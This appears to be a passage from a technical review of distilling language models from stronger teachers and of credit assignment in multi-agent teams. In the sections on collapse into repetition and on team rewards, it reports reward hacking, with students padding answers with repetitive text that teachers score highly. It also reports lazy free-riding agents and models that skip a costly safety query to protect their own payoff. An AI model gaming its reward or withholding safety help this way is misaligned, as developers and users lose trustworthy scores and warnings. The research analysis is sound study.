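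They advise checking first that copying improves the student at all, and then preferring the stronger teacher if it is much stronger. The evidence for the second part is weak and comes mainly from two tasks, Dyck Languages (closing brackets in the right order) and Word Sorting. Word Sorting is also among the eight tasks with signs of a gap. On both tasks, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions as the weaker one. When the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, most of the stronger teacher's advantage disappeared. It had helped by solving more problems, and there is little sign that it explained them better.

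### Which comparison to believe

This largely reconciles the reply with Yang and colleagues, whose teachers all worked on the same 5,000 problems. A stronger teacher then has little chance to benefit from solving more problems, so the style of its solutions matters more. A developer should worry about the match between teacher and student when several teachers can solve a fixed set of problems, but when most teachers can't solve the problems, the developer needs one that can.

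Cao, Zeng and colleagues saw a hint of both effects in one experiment. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of GSM8K's problems. Trained on the easy problems, the student scored 44.0% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 43.2% with a 7-billion one. Trained on the hard problems, it scored 42.0% with the smaller teacher and 42.4% with the larger. These differences are about eleven and five test questions, so they are weak evidence for the researchers' proposal to start with a weak teacher and easy problems, then move to stronger teachers and harder problems. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) instead adapts the teacher before its student starts copying.

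Yang and colleagues report scores only for students after copying, so their results show which teacher was best but not whether any of them helped. Their students were also base models, which have had no training in following instructions and so probably had much to gain. By contrast, Kajitsuka and colleagues found the damage in models that had already had such training. Liu and colleagues' models, which had finished reinforcement learning, likewise lost seven to eight points when they copied from each other.

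Judging safety also requires a comparison with training alone. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse with one-way distillation than when trained alone. But copying can also do much better. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME problems. The same model scored 72.6% when it was instead trained to copy solutions from DeepSeek-R1. That comparison leaves out the resources used to train R1, but a developer who already has such a teacher doesn't have to spend them again.

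### Chinese companies and American teachers

How much a student model gains from copying has become a diplomatic dispute. Outside research papers, people usually call solution copying *distillation*, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that, according to CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese firms' development strategy. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the charge groundless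 and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that Western labs also use Chinese models as teachers.

Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

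The people Reuters spoke to disagreed about how much this had achieved. A US official said the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan gave examples of such advances, including designs that activate only part of a model for each token. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that public information does not show how large the effect of distillation is, but that it is unlikely to be the primary factor.

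I find Toner's position the most convincing, because the evidence shows how much text the companies collected but not how that text affected their models. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the Chinese developers can do.

The amounts at least suggest that the benefit varied. Using Anthropic's figures, Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much to a large model. Moonshot's 3.4 million and MiniMax's 13 million might together contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, many times the 20 billion in the supervised training data for Olmo 3, an open American model. That much text could noticeably improve a model, though Lambert warns that outputs from some teachers have unexpectedly made students worse. Anthropic's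 figures cover only the exchanges it detected with its own models.

A company can gain only so much this way. According to a White House memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Lambert argues that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the computation goes into generating the model's own attempts, and that a teacher's answers can't replace those attempts.

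## A stronger teacher scoring the weaker model's own attempts

In *on-policy distillation*, the weaker model, or student, writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token. This can improve a small model quickly and with little compute. But the score measures how closely the student resembles the teacher, not whether the answer is right, and in several experiments from 2026, training with a stronger teacher didn't improve the student or made it worse.

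### How the teacher scores a token

The student samples an answer to a problem. The teacher then reads the answer and calculates, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the same token after the same preceding text. If the student gave the token $y_t$ a probability of $p(y_t)$ and the teacher gives it $q(y_t)$, the score is

$$A_t = \log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t)$$

For a token with probability 0.5 under the student and 0.05 under the teacher, the score is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, so training makes the token less likely. A token with a higher probability under the teacher than under the student gets a positive score. The developer uses these scores as advantages in an ordinary reinforcement learning update to the student, keeping the teacher fixed, and the student then writes new answers.

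Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the score is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\big[\log q(y) - \log p(y)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero only when both models give every token the same probability. (It is called reverse because it averages over the student's tokens. The forward version averages over the teacher's.) Raising the average score therefore lowers the divergence, and the update does this by the most direct route:

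$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[A(y)\, \nabla \log p(y)\big] = -\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Differentiating the $\log p$ inside the score would add only a term that averages to zero, for the same reason a constant baseline does.

The table extends the example to every token the student might write at that position.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Score | Expected change to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
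| First | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −0.70 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.02 |

The average score is −0.90, so the reverse KL is 0.90. The third token becomes slightly more likely even though its score is −0.69, because that is above the average. Most scores are negative in practice, so text with only slightly negative scores can become more likely relative to the rest.

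The sum of these divergences over all positions equals the reverse KL between the two models' whole answers. The usual update is simpler than minimising that sum exactly, because it gives each token only its own score, so a token that causes low scores later in the answer isn't penalised for them.

Some developers compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position instead of only the one the student wrote. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that scoring only the written token gave about the same accuracy as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Accuracy was clearly lower only when the comparison was limited to the single most likely token.

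### Practice on the student's own mistakes

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token as a continuation of the student's own text, which avoids the mismatch that lets a copying student's mistakes pile up. If the student drops a minus sign on the third line, the teacher scores the fourth line as a continuation of that error. Agarwal and colleagues brought this idea to language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024), drawing on earlier work in which an expert advised a learner in situations the learner had created. Alibaba used it in 2025 to pass abilities from larger Qwen3 models to smaller ones, and Thinking Machines Lab then reproduced the method with a fraction of the computation that reinforcement learning needed.

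The drawback, as Zhang points out in a survey, is that the teacher now has to judge text that may contain the student's mistakes and unfamiliar reasoning. To measure how quickly this becomes a problem, Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its continuations were right 37 percentage points more often than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the gap was only 2 points. They also trained the same student with different limits on answer length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 made training unstable late on. In the longest runs, the instability began at the ends of answers and spread towards their beginnings.

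The score only partly meets the second condition of safety, that the reward should reflect what the model did itself. It depends only on tokens the student wrote, so the student can't be rewarded for a partner's success. But it can also depend on how closely the student's style matches the teacher's, so a correct step can get a low score and a wrong step a high one.

### How much a student gains over training alone

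Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained two students, the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two main teachers were the post-trained 1.7B and 4B models after further training with GRPO. The table shows average accuracy in percent, over seven mathematics benchmarks for the base student and the four hardest for the post-trained one.

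| Student | GRPO alone | With the 1.7B teacher | With the 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 22.4 | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.4 | 33.4 | 34.4 |

The base model did clearly better with either teacher than when it trained alone, and it wrote only one answer per problem, compared with eight under GRPO. But it also benefited from all the training its teachers had received, which the comparison leaves out. For the later model, the 1.7B teacher was the student itself after GRPO, so matching that teacher would only equal the result of training alone. The 4B teacher averaged 54.0% on the same four benchmarks, twenty points above the 1.7B teacher, but it raised the student only one point above its solo score. In the HACPO experiments described earlier, one-way distillation left a 1.7B model slightly below the score it reached by training alone.

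The gains also seem to come from making good answers more frequent, with little sign of new abilities. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, used R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to copy R1's solutions. After distillation from JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning, the student's success rate rose on 91% of the AIME problems it could already solve, by an average of about 23 points. But given 256 attempts per problem, and up to 1,024 on problems it had missed, the original student solved 73 problems, including all 65 that the distilled student solved. The loss of eight problems is less certain than the lack of new ones, because only the original student got the extra attempts. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of distillation shrank with more attempts, up to 1,024.

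### Unfamiliar habits and nothing new to teach

Li and colleagues studied when a teacher helps. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two 4B teachers that had broadly similar scores. One was Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, where it answers without a long chain of reasoning first, and the other was the 4B base model after reinforcement learning. The second teacher produced the better student. At the start of training, its most likely next tokens also overlapped more with the student's, which Li and colleagues take to mean that the two models reasoned more similarly. The student trained with the first teacher eventually reached a similar overlap with it but remained less accurate.

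Some of the second teacher's advantage may instead have come from the choice of problems. The students practised on the same problems that this teacher had used for its reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper that a teacher works better on problems from its own training.

But similar habits were not enough for a teacher to help its student. R1-Distill-7B was trained by the same process as R1-Distill-1.5B and scores much higher, but it failed to improve the smaller model. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a version of the 7B model with additional reinforcement learning, improved the smaller model considerably more. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must have learned something that the training it shares with its student did not teach.

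They then reversed the usual direction and made JustRL-1.5B the student. When its teacher was R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it had been before reinforcement learning, its accuracy fell back almost exactly to the earlier level. This is unsurprising, since it was trained to imitate a weaker model. But its accuracy fell to about the same level when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. For a developer, this is the most worrying result in the paper, because a stronger teacher erased the improvement the student had made through reinforcement learning without a teacher.

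### When the best-scoring teacher helps least

Wang and colleagues' base student did worse with the 4B teacher than with the 1.7B one, although the 4B teacher averaged 65.4% on the seven benchmarks and the 1.7B teacher 50.2%. They describe the 4B teacher's student as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but their results table puts it between 9.4% and 13.5%, depending on how they treated extreme scores. Its seven-benchmark average was 0.5 to 3.6 points below that of the 1.7B teacher's student. When the student was the later Qwen3-1.7B, the 4B teacher was better. The same teacher can thus be a poor match for a model at one stage of training and a good match at the next, much like the capacity gap in solution copying.

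Wang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the average score per token that each teacher gave the student's correct and wrong answers. The 4B teacher persistently scored the base student's wrong answers higher, so following it pushed the student towards them. The 1.7B teacher did the same at first but later scored correct answers higher.

This test doesn't predict every failure. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on R1-Distill-1.5B, with JustRL-1.5B as the successful teacher and R1-Distill-7B as the failed one. Given one correct and one wrong answer chosen at random, the successful teacher would score the correct one higher 73% of the time and the failed teacher 75% of the time. So a teacher can usually score correct answers higher than wrong ones and still give token scores that don't help the student produce correct answers.

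In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) examined the tokens directly, without training anything. Their students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They sampled 200 answers to each question, then restarted the student from important points in those answers with different next tokens to see which tokens most often led to a correct answer. If token $j$ has probability $p_j$ and leads to success with probability $s_j$, the best local change to its logit is proportional to $p_j(s_j - \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the student's average success from that point. They compared the direction of this ideal update with that of the teacher's update, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

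On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, the 0.6B student averaged 0.047 when its teacher was a copy of itself that could see a correct solution. With 4B, 8B and 14B teachers that saw no solution, it got 0.016 to 0.018. The 1.7B student got its best result, 0.053, with the 8B teacher, and 0.050 with a copy of itself that saw a summarised solution. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a very small model can't use a much larger model's way of reasoning.

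These numbers are all small, and most have margins of error between 0.02 and 0.03, so their ranges overlap. If only two next tokens are possible, any update raises the probability of one and lowers the other's, so the comparison can only give 1 or −1. An average of 0.047 would then mean that the teacher's direction was right about 52% of the time. The more reliable finding is that teachers gave better directions on wrong answers than on right ones (0.044 against 0.011 for the smaller student on BoolQ), which supports reserving the teacher for problems the student fails.

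### Learning that stops early

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed seven pairs of models through 200 updates. In two pairs, the teacher was the student after more reinforcement learning, and in the other five it was a larger model. The table shows how much of the initial divergence each run removed at its best point, and how much of the accuracy gap the student closed by the end.

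| Student | Teacher | Divergence removed | Accuracy gain (points) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, on code | Itself after RL | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, on code | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Itself after RL (JustRL-1.5B) | 96.3% | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 16% |
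| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL | 65.1% | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14% |

With all the larger teachers, the divergence soon stopped falling, and much of it remained. Yet one of these runs produced the largest accuracy gain, raising Qwen3-1.7B from about 21% to 43%, so a student can learn a great deal without coming close to matching its teacher. The Skywork result also qualifies Li and colleagues' conclusion, because that teacher had something new to teach and its student still closed only a fifth of the gap.

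To locate the cause, Zhao and colleagues treat training as a continuous process with very small steps. The average divergence $\mathcal{L}$ then falls at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt} = -2\mu(1+\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\|g\|^2}{2\mathcal{L}}$$

where $g$ is the gradient used for the update. The factor $\alpha$ measures whether the resulting change in what the student writes helps the update ($\alpha > 0$) or works against it. Learning can therefore stall because the gradient is weak compared with the remaining divergence, or because $\alpha$ is close to −1 or below it.

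In the three larger-teacher runs they examined, their estimate of $\mu$ fell about tenfold while over 60% of the divergence remained. The value of $\alpha$ did not explain the stall in the code run, but at roughly a third of the checkpoints in the two mathematics runs it was low enough to cancel progress. These measurements don't fully explain the stall, because they don't show why the gradient becomes weak. The estimate of $\mu$ also includes noise from small batches, and a cleaner estimate of the gradient in the code run stayed roughly constant after step 20.

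### Collapse into repetition

Some students get worse in a more obvious way. Cui and colleagues had Qwen3-4B teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base and limited each answer to about 8,000 tokens. The table shows how each model answered AIME problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

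The student's accuracy rose, but the student had almost completely lost the ability to finish an answer. This problem was not visible in the training loss, which fell as smoothly as in a successful run.

Cui and colleagues then ranked answers the student wrote before training by the teacher's average score per token. The highest-scoring tenth were hardly ever correct and were unusually long and repetitive, although the teacher almost never writes such text. The researchers call the result *reward hacking*, meaning the student got better at earning the score while its answers got worse.

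Repetition can score well because it is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared several times, both models give another copy a high probability, so each further copy scores near zero, which is better than most text. Padding can also raise a low average score. If a wrong 500-token solution has a total score of −100, its average is −0.2. Padding it to 4,000 tokens with text that scores zero raises the average to −0.025. Wang and colleagues saw students drift into endless answers in this way. They also saw a student write a safe opening that the teacher scored highly, then stop before attempting the problem.

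### A token the student could not learn

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, trace a very similar collapse to a single token. Their student was again Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and their teacher was Qwen3-8B. The two models end their answers with different special markers. The teacher gave the student's marker an extremely low score, so the student learned not to use it. But the student almost never wrote the teacher's marker, so it had no chance to learn that one instead. It therefore kept writing until it began repeating itself. By then the teacher's scores could not correct it, because the teacher also tended to repeat when it continued such text.

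Reverse KL causes this difficulty because it weights each token by the student's probability. Suppose the student gives its own marker a probability of 0.9999 and the teacher's marker 0.0001, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The expected update raises the logit of the teacher's marker by only 0.0014, in the units of the earlier table. Forward KL would raise it by 0.99, about 700 times as much.

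Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by treating the two markers as the same token, which cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 95% to 25%. Ignoring the scores on the markers worked equally well. They also gave five ordinary tokens very low scores, one at a time. Each time, the student switched to alternatives and its accuracy fell slightly. A mismatch seems to cause collapse when the student has no substitute for the token it loses.

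This account helps explain several of the failures above. Unfamiliar habits hinder learning because a student can't be rewarded for tokens it never writes. Zhang and colleagues also found that R1-Distill-1.5B gave less probability to R1-Distill-7B's preferred tokens than to JustRL-1.5B's, and learned less from the larger model. Stalled learning may arise partly because all positions in an answer share the same parameters, so an update at one position can cancel or reverse another. When they updated a single position, the token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its score, but when they updated many together, only about half the tokens did so. That proportion was similar for all the pairs they tested, so it can't by itself explain why only some students stall.

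Cui and colleagues blame the collapse on a teacher that favors repetitive text, while Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the repetition follows from losing the ability to stop. Both used the same student and Qwen3 teachers, so mismatched end-of-answer markers may well have caused both collapses. Repeating Cui and colleagues' run with matched markers would settle this. Mismatched markers cannot explain every failure, though. Wang and colleagues saw endless answers from a pair of later Qwen3 models, which should end their answers in the same way, and Li and colleagues saw instability when they paired R1-Distill-1.5B with its own descendant.

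Some students also got worse because they learned the wrong thing, not because they failed to learn. JustRL-1.5B lost its earlier gains when it matched its teachers too closely. A teacher that scores wrong answers above right ones does more damage the better its student learns.

### What the remedies achieved

The table gives average accuracy in percent with and without each remedy. The benchmarks differ between papers, so figures are comparable only within a row.

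| Remedy | Student | Teacher | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Warm start (Zhao and colleagues) | R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Warm start (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| Masking cut-off answers | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| Masking cut-off answers | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 10.9 |
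| Masking cut-off answers | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Clipping extreme scores | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Forward KL where needed | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 18.1 |

In a *warm start*, the student copies solutions written by the teacher before it begins on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues proposed this method and found a lasting improvement in Qwen3-1.7B-Base after it copied 200,000 teacher answers. Zhao and colleagues found no benefit, most likely because their students had already been through post-training. The students that benefited were base models, which had more to learn about the teacher's format and style. Copying would also teach a base model the marker that the teacher uses to end an answer.

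It is less clear how much the distillation itself adds after a warm start. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it raised the 1.7B student's score only from 20.1% to 20.9%, while an 8B student's score rose from 52.9% to 58.1%. The smaller student also became less likely to get at least one right answer in eight attempts (from 38.1% to 35.1%).

Masking leaves out of the update any answer that reaches the length limit. It prevented Cui and colleagues' student from collapsing, even though only about 10% of the student's answers still counted. With the 8B teacher, the student's average score rose by half a point, but its scores fell on two of the four benchmarks. On the same four benchmarks, Wang and colleagues' base model averaged 15.5% after GRPO alone, more than any of the masked students. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training problems and length limits,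 but it suggests that preventing collapse doesn't make distillation better than GRPO alone.

Li and colleagues also tried choosing prompts to suit the teacher. Using the instruction wording from the teacher's training improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, and so did using problems from that training. But those problems also made the student's answers much less varied, so they recommend mixing in problems the teacher wasn't trained on.

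The last remedy in the table, from Zhang and colleagues, switches to forward KL at positions where the student gives less than 20% of its probability to the teacher's likely tokens, or where it badly underestimates a large share of them. It increased training time by at most 7%, and the average gain in mathematics ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 points across three sizes of student.

### The guarantee for a nearby teacher

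Zhao and colleagues prove one case in which on-policy distillation must make progress. The teacher has to share the student's architecture and tokenizer, so that the difference between them is a list of parameter changes $\Delta$ with length $\rho$. If $\rho$ is small, the divergence near the teacher is shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. The steepness in each direction is an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the student's Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes affect its probabilities. The part of the divergence in that direction shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. For any cutoff $\delta > 0$, the theorem gives

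$$\mathcal{L}(t) \le e^{-\delta t}\,\mathcal{L}(0) + E_\Delta(\delta) + O\!\left(\rho^3 + \frac{\rho^4}{\delta}\right)$$

where $E_\Delta(\delta)$ is the part of the initial divergence that lies in directions with steepness $\delta$ or less.

Suppose half the divergence lies in a direction with $\lambda = 1$ and half in one with $\lambda = 0.01$. At $t = 2$, 2% of the first half and 96% of the second remain, so about 49% of the original divergence is left. Training can therefore appear to stall even with a nearby teacher, if the teacher differs from the student mostly in shallow directions.

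Two teachers in the experiments were descended from their own students, and their parameters differed from the students' by only 0.03% and 0.5%. That fits the theorem, though Zhao and colleagues didn't check its other conditions on these models. The theorem doesn't apply to a larger teacher, because $\Delta$ is undefined when the models have different numbers of parameters. It guarantees little for a distant teacher of the same size, because the error terms grow quickly with $\rho$ and the period for which the bound holds shrinks in proportion to $1/\rho$. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a more complicated optimizer.

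The guarantee is also of limited use to a weaker model because both nearby teachers were versions of the student that had been trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Distillation left the student about two points below one of them and five points below the other, so it would have been better to use the models that reinforcement learning had already produced. The theorem also guarantees only that the student will approach its teacher, whether or not the teacher is better. When JustRL-1.5B is the student and the model it was trained from is the teacher, the two are just as close, and in Li and colleagues' experiment JustRL-1.5B returned to that model's accuracy.

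## Reward given to the wrong member of a team

In the methods described so far, the weaker model writes or copies whole answers. In a team, each model writes one part of a joint answer, and all usually receive the same reward for the result. That reward can stay high even when the weaker model contributes nothing or does harm.

### A hint that hurts

Suppose a weaker model reads a problem and writes a hint, and a stronger model reads both and answers. The stronger model is right 80% of the time alone and 70% of the time with the hint. The team earns an average reward of 0.7, which looks good to a developer who tracks only the team's score. If the weaker model solves 20% of such problems alone, it now earns 3.5 times its usual reward, even though its hints make the stronger model less accurate.

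Suppose also that the weaker model leaves the hint blank one time in ten, and that all its other hints are equally harmful. The mean reward is then 0.71. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, the weaker model gets an advantage of 0.29 when its partner answers correctly and −0.71 when its partner fails.

| Hint-writer's output | Share of attempts | Partner is right | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
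| A hint | 90% | 70% | −0.01 |
| A blank | 10% | 80% | 0.09 |

A harmful hint therefore receives a positive advantage seven times out of ten. The choice between a hint and a blank accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in these advantages, and the partner's luck accounts for the rest. The team would need more than 700 attempts for the difference between the two averages to reach twice its standard error.

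Over a long training run, the luck averages out and the small remaining signal favors blanks, so the hint-writer learns to leave its hints blank. This raises the team's success rate to 80% but doesn't benefit the weaker model. It now receives a reward of 0.8 for doing nothing (*free-riding*), and its updates contain only noise. If it had never left a hint blank, it would not even have learned that blanks were better.

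Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that a shared reward gives each member the right update on average if the goal is the team's success. However, each individual update also depends on chance variation in what the other members do. A shared reward therefore does not meet the second condition of safety, that a model's reward should reflect what it did itself. The goal of team success also need not include making the weaker model more able.

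### How one partner's part shrinks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a similar decline in ReMA, an existing training method for two agents. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps, taking turns until they reach an answer. ReMA gives every turn the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right.

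To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the tokens of one step and recorded how much this changed the probabilities for the next step. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank or summarized what its partner had just written. Zhang and colleagues call it a *lazy agent*. Prompting the agents to avoid trivial responses narrowed the gap in influence but didn't close it.

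The team did worse than one model trained alone with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model in both roles | One model, GRPO | ReMA team | Team with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

The remedy adds a reward for influence, averaged over similar steps in different attempts so that one odd phrasing doesn't determine the result. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards the agent for doing so when this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. Finally, it stops dividing each attempt's update by the number of turns.

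Zhang and colleagues blame that division for the laziness. A success in two turns reinforces each turn twice as strongly as a success in four, and exchanges with a lazy agent were shorter early in training. But a failure in two turns also penalizes each turn twice as strongly as a failure in four, although the paper states the opposite. If short and long exchanges succeed equally often, the two effects cancel on average, so the division is at best part of the explanation. Still, when the researchers put the division back into their finished method, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 7.5 points on the four benchmarks they tested. Leaving out the influence reward lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 10 points. The largest drops were on AMC23, where 10 points is four problems.

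A hint can influence a partner without helping it. The hint in the worked example has a lot of influence because it turns some of the partner's right answers into wrong ones. A bonus for influence would encourage the weaker model to keep writing that hint, and only the noisy team reward would discourage it.

### When helping has a cost

An agent may also contribute little because helping lowers its own payoff while others receive most of the benefit. Economists call this *moral hazard in teams*, after work by Bengt Holmström. Suppose an effort lowers an agent's payoff by $\kappa$ and raises the team's output by $\Delta Y$, of which the agent receives a share $\alpha$. The effort is worthwhile for the team if $\Delta Y > \kappa$, but for the agent only if $\alpha\,\Delta Y > \kappa$.

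Malenfant (2026) built a text game around this gap in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, and to do so it incurs a query cost $k$ and gives up a question of its own, worth 0.35. It can then post a warning.

In one experiment, scripted partners ensured that the team succeeded only if the tested model made the query. With two agents, success was worth 1 in total, so the model gained from querying only if its share exceeded $0.35 + k$, where $k$ is the penalty for the query. For example, when $k = 0.2$, a model that receives half the team's reward loses 0.55 by querying and gets back only 0.5, although the team earns 1.

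OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary closely. It never queried when its share was just below the boundary, queried in 69% of decisions at the boundary, and always queried just above it. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply. Anthropic's models were more willing to help when doing so reduced their own reward. In those decisions, Claude Opus 4.8 queried 46% of the time and Fable 5 98%, although both had correctly identified which choice would earn them more reward. Yet in the full game, without scripted partners, Fable 5's query rate fell from 56% when queries were free to 6% at a query cost of 0.15, so willingness to help in one setting does not reliably predict willingness in another.

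These models were responding to payoffs described in their prompts, and their weights did not change. Malenfant also tried automatically optimizing the instructions for the game's score. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, this raised team success from 22% to 100%, but the team's members almost stopped helping each other, and the share of decisions in which the model queried fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions exploited the fact that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Malenfant then changed that pattern in two ways, and success fell to 12.5% with one change and to zero with the other.

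Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, replays the same situation with and without the query, using pairs of situations that look identical but differ in hidden facts. It credits a query only with the net gain the query causes. In five models, the resulting instructions kept the agents querying under all three patterns, though the smaller open models still had trouble using the warnings they received.

### Credit for the difference an agent makes

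The same comparison can provide a signal for training the models' weights. An agent's *counterfactual credit* is the team's reward with the agent minus the reward without it. For the hint-writer, this is $0.7 - 0.8 = -0.1$.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a "Thinker", which writes preliminary reasoning, and a "Solver", which answers. For every joint attempt, the method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer once without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the joint reward minus this solo reward. In the example, the credit would be 1 in 14% of cases (right together, wrong alone), −1 in 24% (wrong together, right alone), and 0 in the rest, which averages −0.1.

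This negative average doesn't push the Thinker towards silence, because CCPO compares each credit with the average for the same problem, so a harm that all hints share cancels out. Even without that step, the −0.1 would have no effect on the average update. The Solver's solo reward doesn't depend on which hint the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it acts as a baseline. Li and colleagues prove this for their method, and Ben-Gal and Tong prove it for a wider class. Apart from the effects of rescaling, counterfactual credit therefore gives the Thinker the same average update as a shared reward, and can help only by reducing noise.

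In the example, subtracting the score of a single solo attempt raises the variance of the reward from $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ to $0.21 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.37$, because the solo score also varies by chance. Averaging many solo attempts would avoid most of this increase but would take more compute. *Compositional RL* (2026), which trains one model among fixed collaborators, also subtracts the score the collaborators get without the learner.

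The average credit does affect the Solver. CCPO rewards the Solver for a mixture of joint and solo answers, and gives the joint answers less weight when the Thinker has been unhelpful. A record like the hint-writer's would lower that weight from 50% to about 46%.

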